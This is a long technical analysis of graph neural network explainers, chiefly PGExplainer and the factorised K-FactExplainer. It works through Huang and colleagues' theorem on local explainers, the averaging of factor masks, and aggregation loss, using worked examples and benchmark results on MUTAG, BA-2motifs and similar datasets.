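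Zhang and colleagues' solution is to attach the explanation to the supposedly irrelevant part of another graph before running the GNN. This raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs, but only from 0.843 to 0.871 on MUTAG, where results varied by about 0.08 between runs. So how the GNN responds to fragments can matter a great deal, even when the objective is right in principle.

### What it costs to show both motifs

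The calculation now assumes that the explainer can show only motifs that are present, and that the GNN classifies both whole graphs and explanations perfectly. It ignores any copies of A or B that occur in the background by chance. A graph with one motif must have that motif as its explanation, and a graph with neither gets an empty explanation. Only the 9% of graphs that contain both motifs allow more than one explanation.

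| Rule when both are present | Probability of showing nothing | Only A | Only B | A and B | I(G, G′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| show both | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.76 bits |
| show the first, A | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.50 bits |
| flip a coin | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0 | 1.42 bits |

The first two rules involve no chance, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the explanation. For the rule that shows both motifs, this is

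0.49 × log₂(1/0.49) + 2 × 0.21 × log₂(1/0.21) + 0.09 × log₂(1/0.09) = 1.76 bits

With the coin flip, the explanation has an entropy of 1.51 bits. The flip is used in 9% of graphs, where it adds one bit of randomness unrelated to the graph, so it contributes 0.09 bits on average. Subtracting this leaves 1.42 bits of information about the graph.

All three rules preserve the prediction, so the cross-entropy is the same for each, and the ranking holds for every positive α. The objective therefore rewards dropping the redundant motif. The coin flip scores best among all rules that show one or both of the motifs present, because an explainer that shows both could discard one at random, and by the data processing inequality this can't add information about the graph.

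The size limit does not affect this result. If each motif has five edges, explanations average 3 edges when the explainer shows every motif and 2.55 when it shows only one, so both satisfy an average limit of five edges.

With a large enough α, the same objective keeps both motifs when both are needed to reproduce the prediction, as with the "and" and sum classifiers. Under "A or B", one motif is enough to reproduce the output, so the objective doesn't preserve both even when either could have produced it.

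Real GNNs are rarely so clear-cut. A GNN might give the label 1 a probability of 0.99 when the input contains both motifs and 0.95 when it contains one. Showing both then lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.06 bits, and only in the 9% of graphs that contain both. Showing both also takes 0.34 bits more than the coin flip, so it becomes the better rule only if α exceeds about 64. A large enough α can therefore keep the second motif in the explanation, provided that this motif makes the GNN more confident.

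GNNExplainer and PGExplainer don't compute I(G, G′) directly, but their size penalties push in the same direction.

A strong penalty can even damage structure that the prediction needs. Tai and colleagues increased the size penalty of SMGNN on BA-2motifs, where each graph has just one motif. Accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weaker penalties, then fell to 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1. The scores of the motif's edges also became more sensitive to changes in neighbouring edges' scores.

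### Several factors under the same objective

Using several explanation factors doesn't change this calculation. A list that shows A and B separately reveals at least as much about the graph as one subgraph containing both, so its penalty is also at least 1.76 bits. At the optimum, an explainer with many factors would still show only one motif, as Huang and colleagues intend.

If a factorised explainer does keep both motifs, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in its architecture or in training that stops short of the optimum. The objective may also lack the penalty. Huang and colleagues say they train their explainer by minimising the cross-entropy alone. With a perfect GNN, that loss is the same for A, B, the two together and the whole graph, so it neither rewards nor punishes keeping the second motif.

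To reward an explanation for keeping both, an objective needs a target that changes when either is missing. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the same outcome doesn't guarantee the same cause, and proposes matching the explanation's embedding to that of the whole graph. If the readout adds up the node embeddings, leaving out B changes the sum even when the label stays the same. But so does leaving out parts that have no effect on the label, so this objective can also reward an explanation for keeping them.

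## Why can a local explainer not pick one motif out of several?

When either of two motifs is enough for the label, the modified objective favours showing just one of them. Huang and colleagues argue in their Theorem 2 that PGExplainer and similar methods can't pick just one, because they score each edge from its surroundings alone. This theorem is their main reason for using several explanation factors.

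### What makes an explainer local

The r-neighbourhood of a node v consists of all nodes at most r steps from v, with their features and the edges between them. Huang and colleagues call an explainer r-local if it meets two conditions:

1. Whether v belongs to the explanation depends only on the r-neighbourhood of v, apart from chance.
2. The explanation contains an edge of G exactly when it contains both end nodes.

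In graph classification, PGExplainer scores an edge using only the embeddings of its two end nodes. In a GNN with ℓ layers, each embedding depends only on the graph within ℓ hops of its node, so Huang and colleagues conclude that PGExplainer is ℓ-local.

When a benzene ring has a nitro group at each end, the two nitrogens are five bonds apart. A GNN with three layers carries information across only three bonds, so replacing one group with a hydrogen atom would not change the scores of the other group's nitrogen–oxygen bonds. If the groups were on neighbouring carbons, the nitrogens would be only three bonds apart, and those scores could change.

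The radius ℓ is slightly too small for PGExplainer, which includes v if it keeps any edge of v. The score of that edge also depends on the embedding of v's neighbour, which reaches one step further. Some GNNs add another step. For example, *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan, 2023) describes the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each message by how many neighbours each of its two nodes has, so the neighbours of the outermost nodes also affect the score. PGExplainer can also break condition 2 by keeping two sides of a triangle and dropping the third. None of this changes the main point that the scores have a fixed reach.

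The limit disappears if the GNN is deep enough. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019) shows that message passing is equivalent to a standard model of distributed computing, in which computers exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. With unlimited memory, every node can hold the entire graph after as many rounds as the longest distance between two nodes. The limit also does not apply to a GNN that adds a summary of the whole graph at every layer. Nor does it apply to GNNExplainer, which fits a separate mask to each graph by running the GNN on the whole graph, so the best mask value for an edge in one motif can depend on whether another motif is present.

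### The graphs in Theorem 2

The theorem is about random graphs built as follows:

1. Choose s motifs, each with a fixed position in the graph.
2. Insert motif i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others.
3. Set the label to 1 if the graph received at least one motif, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Add a background that joins each pair of nodes with the same probability p, which is below 0.5. This is an Erdős–Rényi random graph.

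Huang and colleagues also assume that any two motifs are more than r steps apart, where r is the explainer's radius. Each motif must contain a node that is within r steps of all its other nodes. Finally, pᵢ must be at least the probability that the background produces motif i by chance. For a motif with five edges and p = 0.1, that probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

They describe MUTAG as an instance of this model, with NO₂ and NH₂ as the two motifs. The match is loose because a molecule can contain these groups more than once and in any position, and chemical bonds don't form independently at random.

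Part a of the theorem identifies the best possible classifier, which gives the label 1 exactly when the graph contains at least one motif. A graph with no motif can't have the label 1. A motif in the graph was either inserted, which makes the label 1, or formed by chance. For one motif of five edges with p = 0.1, insertion has probability 0.3 and a chance copy without insertion has probability 0.7 × 0.00001, so the odds favour the label 1 by about 43,000 to 1. The assumption about pᵢ ensures that label 1 is the better guess for any number of motifs. The rest of the theorem concerns explanations of this ideal "or" classifier, not of a trained GNN.

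### Why a local explainer has to show every motif

Part b states that no local explainer is optimal for this classifier under the modified objective when α, the weight on the cross-entropy, is large enough. The reason is easiest to see with two motifs, A and B, assuming the background never produces either by chance.

If a graph contains only A, the explanation must include all of A, or the classifier would return 0 on it. If B is then added more than r steps away, the r-neighbourhoods of A's nodes stay the same, so a local explainer must still include A. By the same reasoning, it must include B. It therefore includes both motifs, although one would be enough.

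A local explainer can't follow a fixed preference for A. It would have to drop B when A is present and keep B when A is absent, but B's surroundings are the same in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't work either. If the explainer shows A half the time when both motifs are present, locality forces it to show A half the time when A is alone, so half of its explanations for graphs with only A fail.

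### Two motifs and a budget of five edges

Huang and colleagues outline a proof of part b that relies on the size limit γ, which they set to the number of edges in the largest motif. They argue that a local explainer can't include every motif edge with certainty, because the average explanation would then exceed γ. Whether the average exceeds γ depends on how common the motifs are. Suppose A and B have five edges each, so explanations can average at most five edges.

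| Probability of each motif | Average edges if the explainer shows every motif | Average edges if it shows only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |

The published proof works when each of the two motifs appears with probability 0.8. Showing every motif then takes 2 × 0.8 × 5 = 8 edges on average, which exceeds the budget, while showing one motif stays within it. If the probability is 0.3, showing every motif takes three edges on average. A local explainer can then include every motif with certainty, reproduce every prediction and stay within the budget, so the proof fails. For motifs of equal size, the proof works only if graphs contain more than one motif on average.

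The conclusion can still be proved at 0.3 by using the compression term I(G, G′) instead. The proof compares any local explainer with one that shows a single motif, chosen at random with equal probability when both are present.

- If the local explainer sometimes fails to reproduce the prediction, its cross-entropy is higher by some amount δ. The coin-flip explainer pays 1.42 bits for compression, so it has the lower total loss whenever α exceeds 1.42/δ.
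- If the local explainer always reproduces the prediction, it must show every motif present. Its output then reveals exactly which motifs the graph contains, which costs at least 1.76 bits. It loses by at least 0.34 bits for every α.

Part b therefore holds in this example, though the value that α must exceed can differ between local explainers, as the theorem allows. The theorem requires at least two motifs, because a local explainer with a large enough radius can be optimal when there is only one to pick.

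The budget argument would also hold if the limit applied to each graph rather than to the average. Showing both motifs takes ten edges in any graph that contains both, however rare such graphs are. Luo and colleagues proposed such a penalty for PGExplainer, but left it out of their main experiments. The penalty applies only when the mask values in a graph sum to more than a chosen budget.

In a poster about the same work, Huang and colleagues state a weaker version of the theorem, that the three parts hold for some classification problems. They also replace the compression term with the larger of the average explanation size and a threshold β, which they set to the size of the largest motif, 5 in the example. At 0.3, the size term is 5 whether the explainer shows both motifs or one, so the local explainer ties for the optimum. At 0.8, the size terms are 8 and 5 respectively, so the local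 explainer is not optimal. With this objective, the original claim about every such task would be false, so the weaker wording is necessary.

### How far apart the motifs can be

All these arguments hold only if the motifs are more than r steps apart in the whole graph, including its background. An Erdős–Rényi background makes that separation unlikely, since any two nodes can be joined by an edge.

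In a graph of 30 nodes with p = 0.1, where motifs A and B have five nodes each, the probability that no edge joins A directly to B is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The probability that none of the other 20 nodes has edges to both motifs is about 2.5%. The motifs are more than two steps apart only if both conditions hold, which happens in about 0.2% of graphs. For a GNN with three layers, the motifs would have to be even further apart.

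Larger graphs make the problem worse if p stays fixed. In *Reconstructing random graphs from distance queries*, Krivelevich and Zhukovskii (2024) give a threshold for p of about √(2 ln n / n), above which all nodes of a large random graph with n nodes are almost certainly within two steps of each other. A background with p = 0.1 passes this threshold at about 1,500 nodes. Above that size, the 2-neighbourhood of a node usually contains the whole graph, so being 2-local hardly restricts an explainer.

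A large background of this kind also limits the GNN. Adam-Day and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a GCN's node embeddings all approach the same vector as such graphs grow. Inserting a five-edge motif should not prevent this, since it changes only a few of a node's many neighbours. PGExplainer would then give almost every edge the same score and could not find even a single motif. With average pooling, the GCN also gives nearly all large graphs the same label, so it can't match the ideal classifier, which returns 1 for 51% of graphs when each of two motifs appears with probability 0.3.

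The distance assumption is more realistic for sparse graphs. Krivelevich and Zhukovskii show that, over a range of lower densities, a node has about dʳ nodes within r steps, where d is the average number of neighbours. If d is small compared with the size of the graph, a few layers reach only a small part of it. Atoms have few bonds, so two groups in a molecule can easily be out of each other's reach, like the nitro groups at opposite ends of the ring. The theorem's intuition therefore fits some molecules better than it fits the random graphs that the theorem assumes.

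### Choosing among local explainers

At most s local explainers are enough if a selector chooses between their outputs (part c). Huang and colleagues construct one explainer per motif. Each outputs its motif if the graph contains it and nothing otherwise. The selector then outputs the lowest-numbered motif present. For example, if a graph contains motifs 2 and 5, the selector outputs motif 2.

Each of these explainers is local but may need a radius larger than r. In a motif of six nodes in a line, a node near the middle is within three steps of all the others, while a node at one end is five steps from the node at the other. The theorem therefore gives the explainers a radius r′ that covers the longest distance between two nodes of the same motif.

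The selector can't be local because it must rule out motifs 1 to 4 everywhere in the graph before it outputs motif 5. Adding more local explainers would not remove this requirement, since simply taking the union of their outputs would give an explanation that is still local and still contains every motif.

The proof shows that the selector reproduces every prediction and so has the lowest cross-entropy, but not that it has the lowest total loss. In the example with probability 0.3, always choosing A when both motifs are present gives a loss of 1.50 bits, compared with 1.42 for flipping a coin. This is easy to fix by letting the selector flip a coin, since it still chooses one of the local explainers' outputs. The fix relies on the condition that an explanation must be part of the graph, which the objective as written leaves out.

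PGExplainer's cutoff can also act as a crude selector. Its scores are local, but keeping the top K edges means comparing scores across the whole graph. Suppose the edges of A score 0.9, those of B score 0.8 and all others score 0.1. Keeping the top five edges then shows A when both motifs are present and B when A is absent, which a local explainer can't do. Theorem 2 does not rule this out because it applies to explainers that decide on each node locally.

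This selector works only if the cutoff matches the size of the motif and the two motifs have clearly different scores. Two symmetric nitro groups, for example, can have equal scores. With a larger cutoff, both motifs can appear in the explanation. In Luo and colleagues' example molecule, the top ten edges include both nitro groups.

### The optimal explainer still hides a motif

By the standard in Theorem 2, local explainers show too much. The theorem's optimal explainer outputs one motif even when the graph contains several, so it still has collapse loss. The local explainer would be more useful to a chemist who needs to remove every toxic group, because it marks them all.

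Before the selector acts, the construction in part c has a separate output for each motif. Together these outputs give a more complete answer, because they list every motif in the graph. Listing the motifs requires only information from each motif's neighbourhood, while choosing a single motif requires information from outside it. But like the union mask, the list doesn't show whether one motif would be enough.

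The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find such explainers or such a selector. Huang and colleagues' method averages several outputs instead of selecting one, so the optimality in part c does not automatically apply to it.

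## How does a factorised explainer combine its factors?

Huang and colleagues' K-FactExplainer computes one local explanation for each explanation factor and averages these explanations, whereas the optimal explainer in Theorem 2 picks one.

### From node embeddings to one mask

K-FactExplainer extends PGExplainer and trains as follows.

1. As in PGExplainer, the frozen GNN computes the node embeddings, and the explainer joins those of each edge's two end nodes into an edge embedding.
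2. The explainer also joins the embeddings of all the nodes into one long graph embedding.
3. Each of k small networks turns every edge embedding into a probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. This gives k masks, one per factor.
4. Another small network, the gate, turns the graph embedding into k weights that sum to 1.
5. The explainer averages the k masks with these weights.
6. It samples a subgraph from the averaged mask, using the same smooth sampling formula as PGExplainer.
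7. The GNN runs on the sampled subgraph. A gradient step then changes the gate and the k networks together, to lower the cross-entropy between this prediction and the GNN's prediction for the whole graph.

If factor t gives edge e the probability mₜ(e) and the gate gives that factor the weight pₜ, the averaged mask is

m(e) = p₁m₁(e) + p₂m₂(e) + … + pₖmₖ(e)

Suppose three factors give an edge the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. With gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the edge's final score is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.59. An edge with the same surroundings in another graph gets the same three probabilities, but the gate weights may be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, making its score 0.29. The final score can therefore depend on a distant motif, unlike PGExplainer's. With k = 1, the only weight is always 1, so the explainer is as local as PGExplainer.

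The gate applies only one set of weights to the whole graph, and each edge's weighted average lies between the lowest and highest probabilities the factors give that edge. So if every factor gives the edges of motif A a probability near 1, no choice of weights can remove A from the explanation.

The graph embedding joins the node embeddings into one list, so its length depends on the number of nodes, but an ordinary small network needs an input of fixed length. In the experiments, each node embedding had 20 numbers, so the list has 500 numbers for a graph of 25 nodes and 600 for a graph of 30. An implementation has to pad the list or pool the embeddings. Padding keeps the nodes in their stored order, so the same molecule could get different weights if a file listed its atoms in a different order. Pooling by summing or averaging avoids this but discards information about individual nodes.

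### How many factors?

Huang and colleagues bound the number of factors by covering the motifs with small sets of nodes. Every motif node must lie in at least one set, and no two nodes in a set may be further apart than r′, the longest distance allowed within a motif. Each set then needs only one local explainer, because that explainer can reach every node in the set. Two distant house motifs, for example, need two sets of five nodes, so two factors are enough.

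The formal definition calls a cover minimal when r′ is as small as possible. Under a literal reading, the smallest r′ is always 0, since single nodes form a cover of any graph. The bound makes sense only if "minimal" means having the fewest sets.

The proof also requires each motif to lie entirely within one set, because each explainer marks only the motif edges inside its own set and the gate puts all the weight on one explainer. If a cover split a house motif between two sets, the output would be only part of the house. Using one set per motif avoids this and gives the simplest form of the bound, in which one factor per motif is enough if the GNN has at least as many layers as the longest distance within any motif. The longest distance within an NO₂ group is two bonds, so for a three-layer GNN and the two motifs of MUTAG, the bound is two factors. This assumes, as Theorem 2 does, that each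 motif has a fixed position.

A user who already knew the motifs would hardly need an explainer, so Huang and colleagues estimate k from the output of another one, such as PGExplainer. They call this bootstrapping:

1. Run the other explainer on a graph and list every node whose edges have a positive total mask value.
2. Take the listed node with the fewest neighbours. Remove it and all nodes within ℓ steps from the list, and add 1 to the count.
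3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.
4. Do the same for every graph and use the largest count as k.

PGExplainer's probabilities come from a sigmoid function, so they are always positive. Unless someone first removes the low values, the list contains every node that has an edge, and the count reflects the size and shape of the graph instead of its motifs. If PGExplainer marked exactly two distant houses, the count would be 2. Without this step, a plain chain of 30 atoms with ℓ = 3 gives a count of 8 if the procedure takes the inner atoms in order, even if the chain contains no motif. Since k is the largest count over all graphs, one big molecule can determine it.

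On MUTAG the procedure selected k = 60, whereas the proposition would suggest two factors. Some of the extra factors may be needed, because a molecule can contain a group several times and in any position. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound either, because it can be too low if the user removes low mask values and the first explainer has missed a motif. The procedure also removes neighbourhoods that extend ℓ steps in every direction, so two nodes in the same neighbourhood can be 2ℓ steps apart, which may be more than the proposition allows. Huang and colleagues chose k by hand for their main comparison with other explainers.

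Overestimating k costs little time once the explainer is trained. These are the times to explain one new instance, in milliseconds:

| Dataset | PGExplainer | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 2.48 | 3.01 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 5.79 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| BA-Community | 6.48 | 6.16 | 6.42 | 6.81 | 8.39 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.38 |

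On MUTAG, 60 factors take 2.3 times as long as PGExplainer. The GNN computes the embeddings once, and all the factors share them. Differences of half a millisecond are probably noise, since k = 1 took longer on MUTAG than k = 10. The times exclude training, and bootstrapping also requires training another explainer and running it on every graph.

### Averaging two perfect factors

K-FactExplainer outputs a single mask, as PGExplainer does. In the earlier example of the classifier "A or B", suppose each motif has five edges. Factor 1 gives every edge of A a probability of 1 and every other edge 0. Factor 2 does the same for B. If the gate gives each factor a weight of one half, all ten motif edges get a probability of 0.5.

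An explainer that followed Theorem 2 would choose one factor and output its whole motif. K-FactExplainer instead averages the factors and then samples each edge independently. It keeps all five edges of A with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, and likewise for B. At least one motif is complete in only 6% of draws, and about one draw in 500 contains one complete motif and no edges of the other. Both procedures output five edges on average, so a limit on average size either allows both or rules out both.

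The result improves slowly as the gate favours one factor:

| Gate weights for A and B | Samples with a whole motif, after averaging | Samples with a whole motif, after choosing a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6% | 100% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 95% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% |

In this example the two procedures agree only when the gate puts all its weight on one factor. The proof about the number of factors uses such a gate, but training may not produce one. The cross-entropy penalises the broken motifs, and a sharper gate is one way to avoid them. Another is for both factors to mark both motifs, which gives the same union mask as a local explainer. Every sample then contains A and B whole, whatever the gate's weights are, and the cross-entropy is just as low.

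The damage affects samples more than rankings. With equal weights, all ten motif edges tie but still rank above the background, so the AUC is 1 if both motifs count as correct. However, a user who keeps the top five edges may get a mixture of both motifs, whereas weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them all of motif A.

### Which edges belong together

Averaging preserves each edge's overall probability but discards the relations between edges. A covariance measures such a relation. It is positive if two edges tend to appear together, negative if one tends to replace the other, and zero if they are independent. When an explainer chooses factor 1 with probability p and factor 2 otherwise, the covariance of edges e and e′ is

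p(1 − p) × (m₁(e) − m₂(e)) × (m₁(e′) − m₂(e′))

With p = 0.5, two edges of the same motif have a covariance of 0.25, and an edge of A and an edge of B have a covariance of −0.25. The positive sign shows that edges belong to the same group, and the negative sign shows that their groups are alternatives. Sampling from the averaged mask makes every covariance zero. The formula also shows that averaging two factors with nonzero weights loses no information if and only if they disagree about at most one edge. Factors that mark different motifs always disagree about more than one edge, so averaging them always loses information.

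The independence comes from PGExplainer, where Luo and colleagues assumed that, for a given graph, the explanation includes or excludes each edge independently. They introduced this as a relaxation because a graph with M edges has 2ᴹ possible explanations. Under this assumption, the probability of an explanation is a product with one term per edge.

Wang and Shen make a similar assumption in their model-level explainer. They argue that training adjusts all the probabilities jointly, so the learned probabilities depend on one another even though the sampling is independent. This is a fair defence when there is one motif to find, since training can raise the probabilities of all its edges together. It doesn't help when one graph has two alternative motifs, A and B. If every sample must contain a whole motif and the edges are independent, then the same motif has to appear every time, so the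 explainer can't show A half the time and B the other half.

In the earlier example, that coin flip was the best explanation under the modified objective. With independent edges, the best error-free explanation shows the same motif whenever both motifs are present, so K-FactExplainer can't reach the optimum in that example, however many factors it has.

Other methods keep some dependence between edges. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) starts from an empty subgraph and adds one edge at a time. After it chooses an edge of A, the remaining edges of A can become more valuable than those of B. *L2XGNN* (2022) trains a self-interpretable network that can restrict its samples to connected subgraphs with a fixed number of edges. If that number is five and the ten motif edges have equal weights, the two heaviest candidates are A and B. Both methods can therefore return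 whole motifs without an averaging gate, but only one subgraph at a time.

### Averaging before or after the GNN

K-FactExplainer averages the masks and then runs the GNN. The alternative is to run the GNN on each possible explanation and average the outputs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, analysed this difference for self-interpretable networks. Such a network gives each edge a probability, and the correct output is the average of the classifier's outputs over all subgraphs:

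average output = sum over subgraphs S of (probability of S) × (classifier's output on S)

The probability of a subgraph S is a product over independent edges, as in PGExplainer. Averaging the classifier's predictions exactly over all subgraphs takes 2ᴹ runs, where M is the number of edges. Networks such as GSAT instead run the classifier once on a soft mask, in which each edge's weight is its probability. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, the average over four sampled subgraphs gives the label "house", while one run on the soft mask gives "cycle".

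Two simple classifiers show how this relates to the averaging of factors. For the first, multiply the five edge weights of A to get a, do the same for B to get b, and output 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For whole graphs this is the "A or B" rule. The second adds up all ten weights and outputs 1 if the total is at least 5. Both output 1 on the original graph. With the two perfect factors and equal gate weights, the results are:

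| Classifier | Choose a factor, then run | Sample edges independently, run, and average | Run once on the averaged mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole motif | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| total weight of at least 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues study the gap between the last two columns, which comes from how the classifier responds to fractional weights. Ignoring the dependence between edges causes the gap between the first two columns, which can be large even where the other gap is zero. For the total-weight classifier, the averaged mask passes although most random subgraphs drawn from it would contain no whole motif.

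Even in a GNN with only linear operations, giving an edge a fractional weight can produce a different result from averaging over graphs with and without that edge. If two nodes are joined by one edge of weight w, then after two layers part of a node's message has travelled to its neighbour and back, which multiplies it by w². When the edge is present half the time, w is 0 or 1, so w² equals w and averages 0.5. A constant weight of 0.5 gives 0.25. Chen and colleagues prove that the soft mask can't generally reproduce the average once a linear GNN has more than one layer. Their proof raises each edge weight to the power of the number of layers, which fits messages that keep crossing the same edge but not those that move on to new edges. They also measured the gap between the soft mask and the average for GSAT on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, using up to five layers, and found it was smallest with one.

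Their remedy is to sample several subgraphs, run the classifier on each, and average its outputs. On the mildest setting of Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset with misleading background patterns, this gave an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.745 for GSAT. On BA-2motifs, where GSAT already scored 0.989, it reached 0.996. When they replaced the learned edge weights with random ones of similar mean and spread, the sampling version's predictions on BA-2motifs and MUTAG changed two to three times as much as GSAT's, so the sampling version depended more on which edges the explanation highlighted.

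With 100 samples, a training epoch on BA-2motifs took 6.25 seconds instead of 0.70. Prediction stayed about as fast, because Chen and colleagues then trained a new classifier to work with a single soft mask. More samples didn't always help. Early in training, when all edge probabilities are similar, averaging over many random subgraphs can push the network towards a useless solution that gives every edge the same probability.

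According to Tai and colleagues, self-interpretable networks typically sample subgraphs during training but use the soft mask for prediction. K-FactExplainer also samples during training, so it doesn't exactly optimise the result of a single run on the averaged mask. But even at PGExplainer's final temperature of 2, an edge with probability 0.5 gets a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 in 80% of draws. If the GNN responds to motifs with such partial weights as it does to whole ones, training does little to push the gate towards 0 or 1.

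### Could a user look at the factors separately?

The k masks already exist before step 5, so displaying them would require no further computation. But training doesn't ensure that each mask means anything on its own, because the loss depends on the factors only through their average. Suppose factor 1 marked three edges of A and two of B, while factor 2 marked the other five. With equal weights, the average would again be 0.5 on all ten edges, so the cross-entropy loss would be the same as if each factor had marked one motif.

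Averaging is easier to justify when the classifier itself combines several parts. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier made of six "experts", each of which pools the node embeddings differently. A router decides how much each expert contributes to the prediction. The explainer scores the edges for each expert and averages the scores using the router's weights, so each expert has the same influence on the explanation as on the prediction. K-FactExplainer's gate doesn't correspond to any part of the GNN being explained. Even with the router's weights, a merged mask doesn't show which expert relied on which edges.

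Their router uses only the highest-ranked experts for each input. With a gate that kept only the top factor, K-FactExplainer would select one factor, as Theorem 2 describes, instead of averaging them. Training would then need a way to pass gradients through the selection.

Another option is to keep the gate's weights but run the GNN on each factor's mask separately and average the cross-entropies. The loss would be zero for the two perfect factors at any gate weights, but high for the factors that mix edges of A and B, because neither of those contains a whole motif. Every factor with a substantial weight would have to reproduce the prediction by itself, so a user could read it as a separate explanation. Each training step would need up to k runs of the GNN on masked graphs instead of one, and the k selected for MUTAG is 60.

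## Can several factors recover what message passing has lost?

K-FactExplainer averages several masks with weights from a gate. Huang and colleagues argue that this helps even when a graph has only one motif. They reason that a GNN can lose information during aggregation, giving different neighbourhoods the same embedding, and that several factors together make up for part of this loss.

### What the mean, the maximum and the sum keep

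Suppose each neighbour has a single number as its feature. One node's neighbours have the values 1 and 3, and another's have 2 and 2. Both neighbourhoods average to 2, so they are indistinguishable after averaging.

| Neighbours' values | Mean | Maximum | Sum | Sum after replacing x with (x, x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | (4, 10) |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | (4, 8) |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | (8, 20) |
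| 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 3 | 7 | (7, 19) |

The plain sum can't distinguish the first two rows either, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu and colleagues proved that a sum can keep all neighbourhoods distinct if the network first encodes each neighbour suitably, assuming a limit on the number of neighbours and features from a countable set, such as atom types. The last column uses the encoding (x, x²), which is enough for any two neighbours because their sum and sum of squares determine both values. For larger neighbourhoods, the encoding can need more numbers.

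No encoding does the same for the mean or the maximum. The mean depends only on proportions, so it cannot distinguish {1, 3} from {1, 1, 3, 3}. The maximum can show which values occur but not how often.

This loss can reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance. Xu and colleagues tested GNNs on two sets of Reddit graphs in which every node had the same features. Networks that used sums classified 92.4% and 57.5% of the test graphs correctly, while those that used means classified 50% and 20% correctly, which is chance for two and five classes. The mean does much less harm when features are varied and rarely repeat.

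Xu and colleagues showed that even when the sum loses no information, message passing can't distinguish graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test treats as the same. This test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours.

### Why extra factors can't separate tied edges

In graph classification, each factor, like PGExplainer, gives the same score to two edges e and e′ whose end nodes have identical embeddings. The difference between their averaged scores is therefore

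m(e) − m(e′) = p₁(m₁(e) − m₁(e′)) + … + pₖ(mₖ(e) − mₖ(e′)) = 0

This holds for any gate weights and any k. In node classification, the embedding of the node being classified is an extra input, but it is the same for every edge, so the tie remains.

Suppose a graph consists of a triangle and a separate six-node ring, with the same features on every node. Every node also has two neighbours, so all nine nodes have the same embedding after every layer, however wide the network is and whichever aggregation function it uses. If the triangle is the motif, all 18 pairs of a motif edge and a non-motif edge are tied, and the AUC is 0.5 whether there is one factor or sixty.

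More generally, if a share q of such pairs is tied within a graph, the AUC on that graph can't exceed 1 − q/2, so it is at most 0.95 when q = 0.1. Ties between two edges of the same motif, such as the two sloping sides of a house's roof, don't lower the AUC.

The gate can add information because it takes the embeddings of all the nodes as input. Suppose edges of type X form the motif in one graph and edges of type Y form it in another, and each type has the same embeddings in both graphs. A single factor must rank X and Y the same way in both graphs, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Now suppose one factor scores X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1, and a second factor does the reverse. If the gate gives the first factor a weight of 0.9 in the first graph and 0.1 in the second, and gives the second factor the remaining weight, the motif edges score 0.82 and the others 0.18 in both graphs.

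The gate can separate cases across graphs, but not tied edges within a single graph. It mainly reduces locality loss. Because the gate works from the same embeddings as the factors, it can't use information that is missing from all of those embeddings. It can help when a value has disappeared from one node's average but is still present in the neighbour's own embedding.

If the gate weights were constant, the averaged score would depend only on the inputs that a single factor already has, and one larger network could approximate it. Huang and colleagues describe their method as combining "weak" explainers into a stronger one. That may well be accurate, but an explainer that is stronger in this sense uses the embeddings better and does not recover information missing from them.

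### The experiment with wider embeddings

Huang and colleagues tested their claim by increasing the GNN's hidden size from 20 to 80. They reasoned that wider embeddings lose less during aggregation, so if extra factors help by offsetting that loss, they should stop helping when the embeddings are wider. Both datasets are node-classification tasks with one kind of motif, and the scores are AUCs.

| Number of factors | BA-Community, size 20 | BA-Community, size 80 | Tree-Circles, size 20 | Tree-Circles, size 80 |
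|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.758 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.779 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.772 | 0.871 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.768 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.774 | 0.871 |
| 20 | 0.938 | 0.895 | 0.778 | 0.871 |
| 60 | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.778 | 0.870 |

The benefit of extra factors vanishes in the wide networks. Huang and colleagues conclude that these networks have no significant aggregation loss left to reduce.

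The Tree-Circles results fit the narrow network losing something, but they suggest that adding factors recovers little of it. With one factor, the wider network raises the AUC by 0.113. In the narrow network, going from one factor to sixty raises it by only 0.020, and going from one to two gives the same gain.

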